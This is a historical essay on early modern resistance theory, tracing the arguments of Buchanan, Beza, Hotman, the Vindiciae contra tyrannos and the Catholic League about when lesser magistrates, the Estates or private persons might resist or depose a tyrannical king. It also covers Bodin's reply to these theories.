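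The lords evidently preferred even a forced resignation to a deposition, since it spared them having to show that they had the right to remove a queen. In December a parliament declared that Mary had brought her treatment on herself by being party to Darnley's murder. She escaped in 1568, lost a battle and fled to England, where Elizabeth wanted to know by what right subjects had forced a queen from her throne.

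George Buchanan, a humanist scholar and James's tutor from about 1570, wrote a much bolder defence. He probably drafted *De jure regni apud Scotos* ("On the law of kingship among the Scots") soon after the abdication, and he published it in 1579. It is a dialogue between Buchanan and Thomas Maitland, Lethington's younger brother.

Buchanan argued that people first came together because nature, which God had made, inclined them to live in society. They chose kings to do justice, and when kings proved unreliable, the people bound them by laws. King and people therefore have an agreement, and whoever breaks it first loses his rights under it. A king who destroys the society he was chosen to protect becomes its enemy. In a just war against an enemy, Buchanan said, the people as a whole or any individual may kill him. When Maitland worried about the consequences, Buchanan said that he was explaining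 what was lawful, not urging anyone to do it. The Scottish parliament condemned the book in 1584.

This argument does not depend on lesser magistrates. Once the king is a public enemy, a shopkeeper has as much right to kill him as a nobleman does. The *Vindiciae contra tyrannos*, a Huguenot treatise published in the same year, denied private persons this right against a lawful king. Buchanan granted it to them on the basis of an agreement between king and people, rather than a promise to God, as Goodman had.

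Goodman's argument is harder for Protestant defenders of the doctrine to reject because most of them shared its premises that idolatry is a crime, that Christians are in covenant with God, and that no ruler can release them from that covenant. The best reply is that one covenant can give people different duties. A whole town may be bound to see that a murderer is punished, though only the judge may sentence him. Knox reasoned similarly when he said that each person should act according to his vocation.

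The reply works as long as some official is willing to act. When none is, it matters what private people promised. If they promised only to avoid idolatry themselves, they can keep their word by refusing to take part and suffering for it, as Calvin taught, and only officials may use the sword. If they also promised to punish idolaters, as Goodman believed, officials have the first duty to act, but private people must do so if officials will not. Goodman's whole case depends on whether God's command to Israel to kill idolaters still binds Christians. Pareus, who did not want Christian states to adopt the law of Moses, could have rejected the argument on that point. A defender of the reply might also say that Israel made its covenant as a nation and could keep it only through its leaders, but people are baptized individually.

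Goodman scolded the English for rebelling against Edward VI to defend the Mass. Like Goodman, those rebels believed that their ruler's government was destroying true religion and that the officials who should have protected it had failed, so by his reasoning they were wrong only about which religion was true.

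## Beza's Right of Magistrates, 1574

In August 1572 the leading Huguenot nobles came to Paris to see Henry of Navarre, Antoine de Bourbon's son, marry the king's sister. On the 22nd a gunman wounded Admiral Coligny. Early on the 24th, St Bartholomew's Day, royal guards and the Duke of Guise's men killed Coligny and dozens of other Protestant leaders, and mobs then killed two or three thousand people in the city. Over the next six weeks Catholics in about a dozen other towns killed thousands more.

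Charles IX at first blamed the massacre on the feud between the Guises and Coligny. On 26 August he told the Parlement of Paris that he had given the order himself, to stop a Huguenot plot. After that the Huguenots could hardly claim, as Condé had in 1562, to be fighting for the king against his advisers.

Some of them looked for another way to keep the old argument. Benert describes an exchange in which the jurist Pierre Carpentier accused the Huguenots of making war without any magistrate's permission, since Condé had died in 1569 and his sons were under age. François Portus answered in 1573 that Condé lived on in spite of death and that the new war was still his. Because this defense relied on a dead man's permission, the Huguenots needed a better theory.

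Protestant towns were already resisting the crown. La Rochelle, a port on the Atlantic, refused to admit the governor whom Charles sent and held out against a royal siege in 1573. In the south, Huguenot assemblies at Millau and Nîmes drew up a republican system of government with its own magistrates between 1573 and 1575. Benert thinks that this experience taught Huguenot writers to see magistrates as agents of the community. The Millau assembly met only in December 1573, rather late to have influenced a book published in 1574. But Huguenot congregations had elected their own elders since 1559, and a synod had chosen two military "protectors" for the south-west in 1561.

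### Hotman's history of the Estates

François Hotman, a Protestant law professor who fled from Bourges to Geneva after the massacre, published *Francogallia* in 1573. He argued from the chronicles that the kingdom founded by the Gauls and Franks had been an elective monarchy. A public council, later called the assembly of the three Estates, had chosen kings, deposed them and directed the government. In his account, the king was a magistrate who served for life, and the great officers of the realm were appointed by the council or with its advice.

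If this history was right, the Huguenots were asking to restore the old constitution, and the king's claim to rule alone was the innovation. But Hotman used "council" loosely. Benert points out that a few of his examples were real meetings of the Estates General, while most were smaller gatherings kings had called for particular purposes. The confusion was useful to later writers. Because ordinary magistrates had sat in some of these councils, Hotman's readers could easily see a royal judge or governor as a member of the Estates and therefore an officer of the people.

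Hotman wrote little about armed resistance. He did defend the nobles of the League of the Public Weal, who fought Louis XI, arguing that they were trying to obtain a council the people had asked for. The first edition gave the people power over the king, but the 1576 edition often narrows this to "the people, that is, the estates". Benert suspects that fellow Huguenots had warned Hotman how seditious the original wording sounded.

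### The governor receives his orders

Theodore Beza had led the church of Geneva since Calvin's death in 1564. According to Benert, his 1560 confession of faith allowed resistance by the seven German electors and, in other monarchies, by the Estates, but not by inferior magistrates who hardly differed from private persons. In 1568 he told a group of Dutch exiles that they were wrong to think ordinary magistrates could resist a tyrant. By 1574 he had changed his mind. His treatise on the right of magistrates appeared without his name, under a title that attributed it to the men of Magdeburg in 1550.

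The treatise consists of ten questions, and one invented case can illustrate most of them. In the autumn of 1572, Charles IX sends the governor of a French town a letter telling him to kill the town's Protestants. The governor is a Catholic who holds a royal commission and has sworn to keep the laws.

The opening questions concern obedience. Like almost everyone before him, Beza held that nobody may obey a command to sin, so the governor must refuse. But he argued that refusing may not be enough, because God also tells people to help their neighbours in danger, each as far as his calling permits. Beza cited Obadiah, an official of King Ahab who refused to kill God's prophets and then hid and fed them. A governor who ignored the letter but let someone else do the killing would have done only half his duty.

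Question 4 asks what a person may do when a ruler wrongs him. The answer depends on which ruler it is.

- If a subordinate official does the wrong, a private subject may appeal to the supreme ruler, as Paul appealed from the governor of Judea to Caesar. He must use the courts and nothing else. He should also consider whether using his right will do any good, since Paul himself chose not to press his case after an illegal beating at Philippi.
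- If one lower magistrate attacks another against the wishes of their common superior, the victim may defend himself by arms, but only after he has tried every peaceful and legal means.
- If the supreme ruler does the wrong, Christians should bear it patiently. Beza added that human institutions do supply a remedy, and he left it for the later questions.

So if a neighbouring governor had forged the letter and then marched on the town, the town's governor could appeal to Charles and fight the neighbour if the appeal failed. A Protestant merchant in the town could only go to court. Neither would yet have a right to fight the king. In the case considered here, though, the letter is genuine.

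### Peoples before rulers

In Question 5 Beza argued that peoples existed before their rulers and made rulers for their own benefit, as a guardian exists for the sake of the ward. Even when God picked a king, the people had to accept him. God had chosen David, but David did not take up the government until the tribes of Israel had freely elected him.

Beza first applied this to usurpers. Like other resistance writers, he let private citizens fight a usurper, but they had to ask their lawful magistrates to act first. They lost this right if the people later consented to the usurper's rule. Beza thought Pompey's side had fought a just war against Julius Caesar, but he would not defend the men who plotted against Augustus after the Roman people had accepted him as ruler.

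Charles IX was no usurper, so the argument from consent favoured him. Beza said that a king whom the people have accepted keeps his authority over private subjects even when he abuses it, because no single citizen can dissolve a public agreement. If each could, Beza argued, a thousand tyrants would replace the one they overthrew. He added that people must keep private contracts even at a loss, so they have all the more reason to keep a public one.

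This is a better reason for banning private resistance than most earlier writers gave. A member of a guild cannot cancel the guild's contract with a builder, however badly the builder has behaved, though the guild's officers may be able to. The merchant in the governor's town is in the same position. Under Question 6 he may leave the country, or stay, pray and endure, but he must not help the tyrant persecute anyone else. The reasoning is less convincing when the king is trying to kill him, since few people would think that a contract made by others obliges a man not to defend himself.

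### Why the governor may fight

In Question 6, Beza divides subjects into private persons, lesser magistrates, and the Estates or similar bodies whose task is to restrain the supreme ruler. Calvin had already given such a task to his ephors and perhaps to the Estates. Beza's larger addition concerned the lesser magistrates, among whom he included dukes, counts and barons as well as mayors and aldermen. He argued that they hold office from the realm.

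1. Some people serve the king personally, in his palace. Others administer justice or command troops, and they are servants of the Crown or kingdom.
2. When a king dies, the kingdom's officers stay in their posts. They therefore depend on "the supremacy as such", the lasting authority of the realm, and not on the man who exercises it.
3. A new king usually confirms them, but this gives them no new right. It recognises an old one, as when a new lord renews a vassal's title to his land.
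4. The king also swears an oath to the realm before he takes up his power. He holds the highest rank in the government, but each officer holds a share of it.
5. King and officers are bound to each other on fixed conditions. A king may dismiss an officer who breaks them, after a hearing under the laws of the kingdom. If the king breaks them, the officers may oppose his violence.
6. The officers have sworn to uphold the laws for the people in their care. The king's crimes cannot release them from that oath.

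The governor may therefore close the gates and fight the royal troops. If he is able, he is obliged to do so, "even by means of armed force". Beza said this does not make him a traitor, because he is keeping his oath to protect the people.

Beza wrote both that a tyrant's misconduct frees officers from their oath and that nothing the tyrant does can free them. Benert treats the first claim as a slip, but the two claims are consistent if they refer to different promises. An officer promises to obey the king on condition that the king keeps the laws, so a tyrant loses the right to that obedience. The officer also promises to protect the people, and the king's tyranny doesn't release him from that promise because the people have done nothing to forfeit his protection.

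Beza relied for biblical support on David and on Libnah, a town of priests that revolted from King Jehoram because he had abandoned God. David is partly a good example, because he was a royal appointee who commanded troops for Saul, and he gathered armed men without attacking the king or invading the rest of the kingdom. But he was protecting himself and his followers more than a district in his charge, and God had already promised him the throne. Libnah fits the argument less well than Beza thought, because the townspeople went well beyond local defence and threw off Jehoram's rule altogether.

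### An office the king can take back

Suppose Charles expects the governor to refuse, so he sends a second letter that cancels the governor's commission and appoints a harsher man. If this makes the governor a private person, he loses his right to fight when he most needs it.

Under Beza's principles, the second letter has no effect, because a king can remove an officer only after a hearing in the form the law requires. A king who ignores this breaks his own oath. The Magdeburg pastors had dealt with the same difficulty by treating such a dismissal as further proof that the superior served the devil. Beza offered a legal rule in place of their theological one, so he needed evidence that it was law.

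Hotman stated the same rule in the 1586 edition of his book, writing that the king could not remove a magistrate of the kingdom unless a council of peers had examined the case. The evidence for this rule was thin. Hotman claimed that everyone in France knew it, but Benert suspects that he had picked it up in conversation with friends, since he would surely have cited legal texts if he had found any. Governors were especially vulnerable because they held their posts by royal commission, not by hereditary right or local election.

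Beza also argued that officers stay in place when the king dies, but that does not establish a right to resist a king. An army's captains keep their rank when their general dies, yet they gain no right to fight his successor. A royalist could agree that the governor served the Crown and still say that only the living king could speak for it. Beza admitted that lesser magistrates take the king's commands and that the king installs them. Jean Bodin, the most important French critic of such theories, argued in 1576 that magistrates have only the power the sovereign lends them.

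To answer the royalist, Beza had to show that "the supremacy" belongs in the end to the people, and for this he relied on Question 5 and on history. He said that noble titles began as public offices whose holders were duly chosen, and that they kept their original authority after becoming hereditary. Benert thinks Beza misunderstood feudal lordship, which was a personal bond between lord and vassal. Benert also notes that recent royal edicts had severely limited the towns' right to elect the officials whom Beza described as elected.

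The oath is the strongest part of the case. Even if the governor's power comes wholly from Charles, Charles gave it to him to protect the town, and nobody can reasonably read a commission to protect people as permission to kill them. This justifies refusing the order, but it does not by itself justify firing on the king's soldiers, because the governor could refuse and resign. To fight them, he needs authority that Charles did not give him, and whether he has any depends on a claim about the origins of French government that Beza could not prove.

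Manetsch (2000), in *Theodore Beza and the Quest for Peace in France, 1572–1598*, calls the systematic defence of lesser magistrates Beza's chief contribution to resistance theory, and stresses that their authority came from the people. *Theodore Beza's De Jure Magistratum* (2021) argues that the treatise developed the thought of Luther, Melanchthon and Calvin, contrary to the common view that it broke with them. This is fair on the role of officials, but Beza broke with Calvin by making those officials answerable to the people.

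### What only the Estates may do

The governor may fight to defend his town, but he may not depose the king. Beza imagined someone asking whether every subordinate could treat the king as a private man and a public enemy. "Not at all," he answered, since that would open the way to every kind of conspiracy. The governor may not march on Paris to seize Charles, and he may not declare the throne vacant or send someone to kill the king. Only the Estates may judge a king, punish him and put another in his place.

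Beza argued from natural law that those who make an agreement can cancel it for good cause, so the people who can elect a king can also dethrone him. The best cause, he said, is that one side has openly broken the conditions for which the other made the agreement. Like Ponet, he also argued from the Church's power to depose a pope. He replied that the Roman maxim placing the ruler above the laws covers only private matters such as wills, and never the laws that make a man king.

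Beza then gave many examples, from Rome and Sparta to Denmark, where the Estates had deposed and imprisoned Christian II within living memory. He thought the Scots would have acted more properly if they had punished Mary Queen of Scots as she deserved, assuming they had proved the charges. Some of his examples are poor. He quoted an oath, which historians now regard as an invention, in which the people of Aragon told their king that together they were stronger than he was. He also argued that the people of Jerusalem killed King Amaziah lawfully, partly because nobody punished them for it, though the Bible calls the killing a conspiracy. But a few pages later, when opponents pointed out that nobody had punished David for adultery and murder, Beza replied that a lack of punishment does not prove that none was due.

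Beza gave much the same history of France as Hotman, in which the Estates chose Pepin and Hugh Capet over men with better hereditary claims. He admitted that kings now succeeded without consulting the Estates and summoned them only when it suited the court. He left honest lawyers to discuss whether a right could lapse through such long disuse, though he clearly thought it could not.

Benert suggests that Beza denied lesser magistrates the power to depose a king because people still thought of them as royal or local officers. A simpler reason is that their territory was limited. A governor had sworn to protect one town, but the throne concerned the whole kingdom. If one governor could depose Charles, the governor of the next town could restore him.

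### When the Estates cannot meet

The French Estates General had not met since 1561, and Charles was not likely to call an assembly that might put him on trial, so Question 7 matters more than its short length suggests. In it, Beza told lesser magistrates to join in demanding a meeting and to defend themselves and their people until they got one. This also helps explain an obscure clause in Question 6 that connects armed defence with the counsel of the Estates. Benert takes it to mean that magistrates could use force only in consultation with the Estates. If so, the rule cannot have applied when the Estates were unable to meet, because the governor could not then have acted in time to save his people.

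Private persons now have a role in resistance. The merchant may go to the governor and remind him of his duty. If the governor decides to resist, the merchant and his neighbours must join him and may lawfully take up arms under his command. If the governor obeys the king instead, the merchant can try the mayor and the aldermen. If they all refuse, he is left with flight, patience and prayer. Goodman would have let him take up arms at that point, but Beza would not, so Beza's theory gives least help in the towns where every official has joined the killers.

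Beza set three conditions on any resistance: the tyranny must be open and notorious, people must have tried all other remedies first, and they must have considered whether resisting would do more harm than the tyranny itself. An order for a massacre easily meets the first. The second can require little when soldiers are already on their way. The third might still stop the governor if the town's walls are weak and a failed defence would lead the army to attack its Catholics as well.

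Beza also let the "saner" part of the magistrates or Estates act when the rest would not, and call in foreign allies. His precedents include the tribes of Israel that made war on Benjamin, and the Romans who invited Constantine to overthrow Maxentius. He did not explain how to recognise the saner part, so a minority that resisted and a majority that obeyed would each consider itself the saner one.

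### Taxes and toleration

In Question 8, Beza excluded ordinary bad government from the theory. A king who taxes too heavily because he is greedy or wasteful is not yet a tyrant, though the Estates may correct him. Beza defined tyranny as "a persistent malice" that works to overthrow the kingdom's basic laws. This definition is close to the worst of the four degrees of injury in the Magdeburg Confession.

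In Question 10 Beza asked whether people could fight for their religion. He did not believe in general toleration, and praised rulers who used the law against Catholics and Anabaptists. He held that subjects whose king had always forbidden their worship could not force him to allow it, and had to endure persecution or go into exile. If a public decree had granted them freedom of worship, however, the king could revoke it only through the same authority that had enacted it. If he revoked it on his own, he was a tyrant and they could resist him under the usual rules.

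This suited the Huguenots, whom a royal edict of 1570 had allowed to worship in certain places. But the king had issued that edict, so he could claim to be the authority that enacted it. Beza might have replied that the parlements had registered it and would have to agree to its repeal, though most would gladly have agreed. The governor does not need this argument, because the people he is protecting have a right not to be murdered, whether or not the edicts allow their services.

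Charles died in May 1574, and two years later his brother Henry III made a peace that gave the Huguenots wide freedom of worship and promised a meeting of the Estates General, the body that Beza had placed above the king. The Estates met at Blois in December 1576. Most Huguenots stayed away because they distrusted the elections, and the assembly asked the king to allow only one religion in France. Benert reports that in 1580 Beza advised Protestants in the Low Countries that lesser magistrates should not resist an edict tolerating Catholics, because the States General there had passed it. By the same reasoning, a Huguenot could defend resistance to what the assembly at Blois had requested only by denying that the assembly was lawful or claiming that the saner part of the kingdom had stayed at home.

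## The Vindiciae contra tyrannos and the Catholic League, 1579–1600

The *Vindiciae contra tyrannos* ("Defences against tyrants") came out in Latin five years after Beza's treatise. The title page named Edinburgh as the place of printing, but Wesleyan University's *Vindiciae, 1580* places the printing in Basel in 1579. The author called himself Stephanus Junius Brutus, after the Brutus who drove the last king out of Rome. Scholars still disagree about who he was. Most name Philippe Duplessis-Mornay, a young Huguenot nobleman who became an adviser to Henry of Navarre, or Hubert Languet, an older diplomat who had served the Elector of Saxony, and some think they wrote it together.

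The book asks four questions.

1. Must subjects obey a ruler who commands something against God's law?
2. May they resist a ruler who breaks God's law or ruins the Church, and if so, who may do it?
3. May they resist a ruler who oppresses or ruins the commonwealth?
4. May neighbouring princes help another ruler's subjects, or are they even obliged to, when those subjects suffer for true religion or under open tyranny?

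Brutus answered no to the first question and yes to the others, with strict limits on who could act. Wesleyan University's summary says that he allowed resistance only when a king breaks the law of God, but this leaves out the third question, the longest part of the book. On the fourth, he thought that a prince who could rescue persecuted Christians and did not was as guilty as their murderers. He also knew that conquerors liked to use such rescues as an excuse, and mentioned Henry II of France, who had made war on Charles V on the pretext of defending the German Protestants.

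### The two agreements

In *A Defence of Liberty Against Tyrants* (1924, a reprint of the 1689 English translation), Brutus found two agreements in the Old Testament accounts of how kings took office. In the first, the king and the people together promise God to be his people and keep his worship pure. In the second, the king promises the people to rule justly, and they promise to obey him faithfully as long as he does.

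Brutus compared the king to a vassal of God. He argued that a king who makes war on God forfeits his kingdom, just as a vassal who betrays his lord forfeits his land. Earlier writers had used feudal law to release a prince from his duty to the emperor. Brutus applied it to the king's duty to God, with the king as the disloyal vassal.

Under the second agreement, people need not obey a tyrant, because they promised obedience on a condition that he has broken. But a broken contract usually only releases the other side, and Benert thinks this agreement allowed the people no more than disobedience. Brutus based the duty to fight on the first agreement and on the oaths that officials had taken to the kingdom.

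### Answerable for the king's debt

In *The Second Question*, Brutus explained the first agreement through the Roman law of joint debtors.

1. Caius and Titus jointly promise to pay Seius a sum of money. Each of them owes all of it, so Seius may collect the whole sum from either.
2. King and people have jointly promised God that they will preserve true worship.
3. If the king breaks the promise, God may demand payment from the people. Brutus thought this more likely than the reverse, because a multitude cannot slip away as easily as one man and has more to pay with.
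4. The people therefore have to restrain a king who turns to idolatry. If they do not, "they make the king's transgression their own."

Private sufferers were usually advised to leave a wicked king to God's judgment. Brutus argued that this advice was no use to the people as a whole, because God's judgment would fall on them too. He cited the three-year famine that struck Israel after King Saul died. God sent it because Saul had broken a sworn promise to the Gibeonites and killed many of them. Since God's law says that nobody shall die for another's sin, Brutus inferred that the Israelites were suffering for their own sin of letting Saul do it.

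But the famine also starved people whom Brutus forbade to fight. A ploughman had no right to stop Saul, so he could hardly be guilty of failing to. Brutus could say that a community shares the consequences of what its leaders neglect, which is true enough of famines and wars. But then the ploughman suffers for someone else's fault, which the argument had ruled out.

Brutus also argued that God would not have made a contract with people who had no power to keep it. A court will not hear a man who has bargained with a slave or a child, and it would insult God to suppose that he had made such a bargain. The people must therefore be able to preserve true worship even against the king's will.

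Brutus expected readers to picture a mob, "that beast of many heads", running the country. He replied that by "the people" he meant those who hold authority from them: the magistrates below the king and the assembly of the Estates. A cathedral chapter can overrule its bishop, and a university its rector, though each canon or scholar ranks below him. In the same way, the whole people is above the king, though each person is below him, and only officers can act for the whole. These officers need not always call an assembly first. Brutus approved of the high priest Jehoiada's secret plot with the leading men of Judah to overthrow Athaliah, because a public assembly would have exposed it.

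Later in the book Brutus compared the people to a ward, who owns an estate but can go to law only through his guardian. This can be reconciled with his earlier denial that God would contract with a child if the denial concerns the people as a body, which can make promises, and the ward comparison concerns private persons, who cannot carry out those promises on its behalf. A town can likewise own land and owe money even though only its council can sign for it. But if every officer betrays the people, they are still bound by their promise and have nobody competent to carry it out.

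### Officers of the kingdom

The argument therefore depends on which officers act for the people. Like Beza, Brutus distinguished the king's household servants, whom the king can dismiss at will, from the officers of the kingdom. These officers include the constable (the commander of the army), the marshals and the peers, and, for particular districts, the dukes, sheriffs and mayors. They receive their authority from the people in a general assembly, and only the people can take it away.

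Brutus went further than Beza by treating the king and the officers as joint guardians of one ward, with the king as a kind of chairman, "principal only in order and degree". In *The Third Question*, he describes a magistrate as "nothing other than the living law" (trans. Garnett, 1994). Benert notes that writers ordinarily reserved this description for monarchs.

Roman law made each guardian responsible for the whole estate. If three of four guardians are robbing a child, the fourth must still protect the property and call the others to account, including the one in charge. This rule supports Beza's claim that a king's crimes do not release his officers from their oath. It also avoids a problem with a simple contract, under which a king could claim to be free of his duties as soon as some of his subjects rebelled.

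Beza had left deposition to the Estates and allowed other magistrates only to defend their people. Brutus divided the duty to resist mainly by territory. Officers of the whole kingdom must suppress the tyrant, and officers of a province or town must drive him out of it. A single officer of either kind may act without a vote of the Estates. Brutus imagined a ship heading for a rock with a drunken pilot, while most of the other officers are asleep or drinking too. A mate who is still sober should pinch the sleepers, but he should also take command and, if nothing else works, "take the king and bind him hand and foot" until he recovers his senses.

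Benert explains that this lone officer acts for the entire kingdom as the "sounder part" of the body to which he belongs, a role that medieval writers on corporations and church councils had sometimes given to one man. But Brutus also held that what the majority of the leading men do counts as done by everyone. An official who wants to resist can therefore appeal to the majority when it agrees with him and to the sounder part when it does not. This hardly matters on a ship, where any sober man can see a rock, but French officials in 1579 disagreed about whether the danger was heresy or the persecution of heretics.

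The historical basis for the distinction was also weak. Brutus admitted that the assembly appointed the officers of the kingdom, or at least used to. In his own day the king chose the constable and the marshals, and had left the constable's post empty since 1567.

### When one town stands alone

If a king set out to abolish true religion, the *Vindiciae* allowed a single city or province that wanted to keep its faith, together with its magistrates, to shut its gates against him and fight. It could do so even if most of the people agreed with the king and nearly all the great officers did nothing.

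Brutus's examples were Libnah, which Beza had also used, and Modin, the home town of Mattathias, who began the Jewish revolt against King Antiochus. He was unusually frank about their weakness, writing that Scripture never expressly approves of Libnah, that the books of Maccabees had little authority in the early Church, and that an assertion needs laws to prove it, not examples. He was also unsure how to judge Mattathias. In the second question he said that custom gave Mattathias no right to restore the kingdom by arms, but in the third he called him a principal man in the state who had done his duty.

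Brutus preferred a legal argument. When Joshua renewed the covenant at Shechem, the magistrates of each town took part and bound their own communities. Each town therefore made its own promise to God and must keep it even if other towns break theirs. Brutus compared Strasbourg and Nuremberg, which had each sworn loyalty to the emperor and would have to take his side even if the princes deserted him for a usurper. A town has sworn first to God and then to the king, so it must likewise hold out for God even when the rest of the realm has gone over to his enemies. Nuremberg was a strange choice, since its leaders had decided in 1531 that the oath to the emperor forbade them to fight him over religion.

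Brutus denied that this was rebellion, arguing that a rebel is someone who attacks. The towns he had in mind would go on paying taxes, obey every lawful order and lay down their arms as soon as the king let them worship. He compared them to a servant who bolts his door against a furious master until the master calms down. This test is useful because an outsider can apply it by seeing whether such a town stops fighting when it is offered freedom of worship. It fits the local magistrates better than the great officers, whom Brutus expected to tie up the king.

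### Private persons and deliverers sent by God

Brutus gave private persons much the same part as Beza had, but in stronger language. Once a single magistrate resists, they must join him "as if God Himself from heaven had proclaimed wars", provided the magistrate isn't using the struggle to set up a tyranny of his own. If none resists, they may leave, as the faithful in northern Israel moved to Judah when their king set up false worship; otherwise they must suffer and pray. Brutus told them to put up with bad princes as they would with storms and floods, and to pay unjust taxes if no magistrate opposed them.

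In the section "Whether private individuals may resist by use of arms", the *Vindiciae* answered the argument from baptism that Goodman had used by dividing the duties of the covenant between magistrates and private persons. Magistrates must keep the Church from ruin. A private person must make sure that he belongs to it and must keep his own body, which Paul calls a temple of God, free from idolatry. God gave magistrates a sword, but gave private persons only "the sword of the Spirit", meaning Scripture.

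Like earlier writers, Brutus let anyone fight a usurper, but he also counted as usurpers those who exploit a weak king's laziness to oppress his subjects. La Renaudie could have used this argument in 1560. If the Guises were usurpers in this sense, he needed no prince of the blood to lead him against them.

Like Calvin, Brutus accepted that God had sometimes given an extraordinary calling to people who held no ordinary office, such as Moses, Ehud and Jehu. He said they were not really private persons, because God had, so to speak, put his own sword in their hands. He pointed to evidence of each calling. God spoke to Moses and worked miracles through him. Scripture says that God raised Ehud up. A prophet had Jehu anointed, and the leading men saluted him as king before he acted.

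Brutus allowed that God might still send such deliverers, but he admitted that the miracles that once confirmed them were now mostly lacking. He therefore wanted any man who felt called to ask himself whether he was free of ambition and had true zeal, right knowledge and a good conscience. He warned the people to remember the false messiahs of ancient Judea and the Anabaptists of Münster, and to beware of a liberator who might turn out worse than the tyrant.

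These warnings are sensible but make poor tests, because fanatics rarely think themselves vain and bystanders cannot observe a man's zeal. The only sign on the list that other people could still check in 1579 was recognition by the leading men, which Jehu received. A deliverer who waited for that recognition would be acting with the support of magistrates.

### The League takes over the argument

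Henry III had no children, and in June 1584 his last brother died. This made Henry of Navarre, the leader of the Huguenots, the next heir in the male line. Catholic nobles under Henry, Duke of Guise, revived the Catholic League, and many towns, Paris above all, joined or supported it. With money from Spain, the League put forward Navarre's Catholic uncle, the elderly Cardinal of Bourbon, as heir.

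Many Huguenots now became defenders of the crown. Hotman, who had argued in his history that the French monarchy was elective, wrote in 1585 in support of Navarre's hereditary claim. Mornay drafted manifestos that presented Navarre as the king's loyal kinsman. If Mornay also wrote the *Vindiciae*, his own book weakened Navarre's claim. According to Brutus, the people choose a royal family but not every branch of it. The nearest heir is born only a prince, and the people may choose someone better if he is unfit. The League made this case against Navarre. The first agreement also helped the League, since no Catholic could believe that a Protestant king would keep God's worship pure.

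In May 1588 the Parisians put up barricades against the king's troops, and Henry III fled the city. That December, while the Estates General were meeting at Blois, his guards killed the Duke of Guise in the royal apartments, and soldiers killed the duke's brother, a cardinal, the next day. In January the theologians of the Sorbonne declared that the French no longer owed the king obedience. Paris shut its gates on him, as the *Vindiciae* had said a faithful town should, and he allied with Navarre to besiege it.

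Jean Boucher, a Paris priest and theologian, set out the League's case in *De justa Henrici tertii abdicatione* ("On the just deposition of Henry III").

1. Kings receive their power from the people on conditions, and the people keep the right to take it back.
2. The Church may also depose a king who endangers the faith, and may release his subjects from their oaths.
3. Henry had murdered two great men without trial, one of them a cardinal, and had protected heretics in spite of his coronation oath.
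4. He had therefore lost the crown on both grounds and become a public enemy, whom a private person could kill.

On 1 August 1589 a Dominican friar named Jacques Clément gained an audience with Henry III outside Paris and stabbed him in the stomach. The king died the next morning. Boucher's book, published shortly afterwards, praised the friar. According to *The Political Thought of the French League and Rome*, an earlier version of the book was a secret document for the League's dealings with the pope, and the League had already accepted tyrannicide by March 1589.

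*The Political Thought of the French League and Rome (1585-1589)* (2018) rejects historians' long-held view that the League simply copied the Huguenots, and traces that view to the nineteenth century. Brutus would have accepted the first of Boucher's steps but not the second, because no Huguenot let the pope judge kings. Another League treatise, from 1590, may be closer to the Protestant model. Nicholls (2012), in *The nature of dominion in De Justa Christianae Reipublicae Authoritate (1590)*, reports that scholars usually regard it as more moderate than Boucher's book and compare it with the Huguenot works of the 1570s.

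Catholic theorists also relied less on lesser magistrates. The Spanish Jesuit Juan de Mariana, writing in 1599, based royal power on the community, as Brutus did. But Benert shows that Mariana treated magistrates as the king's appointees and gave them no part in removing a tyrant. He left that to an assembly, or to any individual who had learned the community's wishes by consulting "learned and serious men". Benert suggests that the reason was practical, since the Jesuits, unlike the Huguenots, had no scattered towns to protect from a hostile government.

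The exchange of arguments in 1584 shows that both parties used the doctrine as a weapon, but this doesn't settle whether it was only that. Laski's *Vindiciae Contra Tyrannos Historical Introduction* calls every influential political work "the autobiography of its time", but adds that ideas soon outgrow the people who first have them. A theory can be sound even if its supporters drop it when it becomes inconvenient. The better test is whether the doctrine would have led to the same conclusion for both sides, and only some parts of it pass.

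The religious part of the argument is weak, because if a town may fight for true religion, then La Rochelle in 1573 and Paris in 1589 had the same right, and only theology could tell them apart. The legal part is stronger, because people who disagree about the Mass can still agree on whether a king has killed someone without a trial. It was also less comfortable for the Huguenots than they admitted. Brutus counted the deposition of Edward II of England as lawful, partly because Edward had beheaded many nobles without legal process. Henry III's killing of Guise was not very different from those beheadings or from the killing of Coligny.

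Still, a Huguenot could have rejected the League's case without abandoning the doctrine. Guise had taken Spanish money and helped to force the king out of his own capital, and on the Magdeburg pastors' scale his murder was an injury to particular people, which did not justify a war. The doctrine clearly gave no case to the friar Clément, who held no office and killed a king with a lawful title. Boucher could say that Henry was already deposed, but a faculty of theologians is not a magistrate, and the Estates General had gone home from Blois without deposing anyone. If Clément thought that God had called him, his only evidence was his own conviction. The League's armies could at least make an arguable case, because Paris had governors, judges and a city council on its side, even if militants had forced some of them into office.

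Navarre, now Henry IV, became a Catholic in 1593 and entered Paris the following March. Boucher went into exile.

### Bodin and Barclay

The lawyer Jean Bodin had published a reply to all such theories in 1576, before the *Vindiciae* and the League's revival. In *The six books of a common-weale*, the 1606 English translation, he agreed that anyone could kill a usurper. When a lawful ruler became a tyrant, Bodin first asked whether that ruler was sovereign.

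In some states, Bodin said, the so-called monarch is only the first officer of a republic or an aristocracy. His examples were the early Roman emperors, the kings of Sparta, the doge of Venice, the German emperor and the kings of Denmark and Sweden. In such places those who hold sovereignty may put the ruler on trial, or use force if a trial is impossible. But the kings of France, Spain, England and Scotland, he said, do not share sovereignty with their subjects. All authority in the realm comes from the king. He may revoke any magistrate's power, and when he is present, the power of every magistrate and assembly ceases. Nobody below him has jurisdiction over him, so his subjects may not try or attack him, either individually or together. Subjects may refuse commands that break the law of God or nature, flee and hide, or suffer death.

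This deals neatly with much of the evidence for resistance. Brutus later cited the fall of Nero, the German emperors deposed in 1298 and 1400, and recent events in Denmark and Sweden, and Bodin had accounted for all of them. He read Calvin's sentence about the ephors in the same way. Calvin was describing popular and aristocratic governments, Bodin said, and about the Estates of modern kingdoms he had only said "possibly". Even in Germany, where the Estates were sovereign, the Lutheran princes had needed the consent of a majority to fight Charles V. (Bodin added that Luther had told them not to, and left out that Luther later gave way.)

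Bodin also worried that people would call any king a tyrant if he raised taxes, kept guards or executed conspirators, and that good princes would be killed as a result. Yet he allowed a foreign prince to overthrow a tyrant, and even called this honourable. This is an odd exception for someone who feared disorder, since a foreign king can misuse the word as easily as a subject can. Despite his theory, Bodin did not stay loyal himself. He was a royal attorney at Laon when the town joined the League in 1589, and he went along with it.

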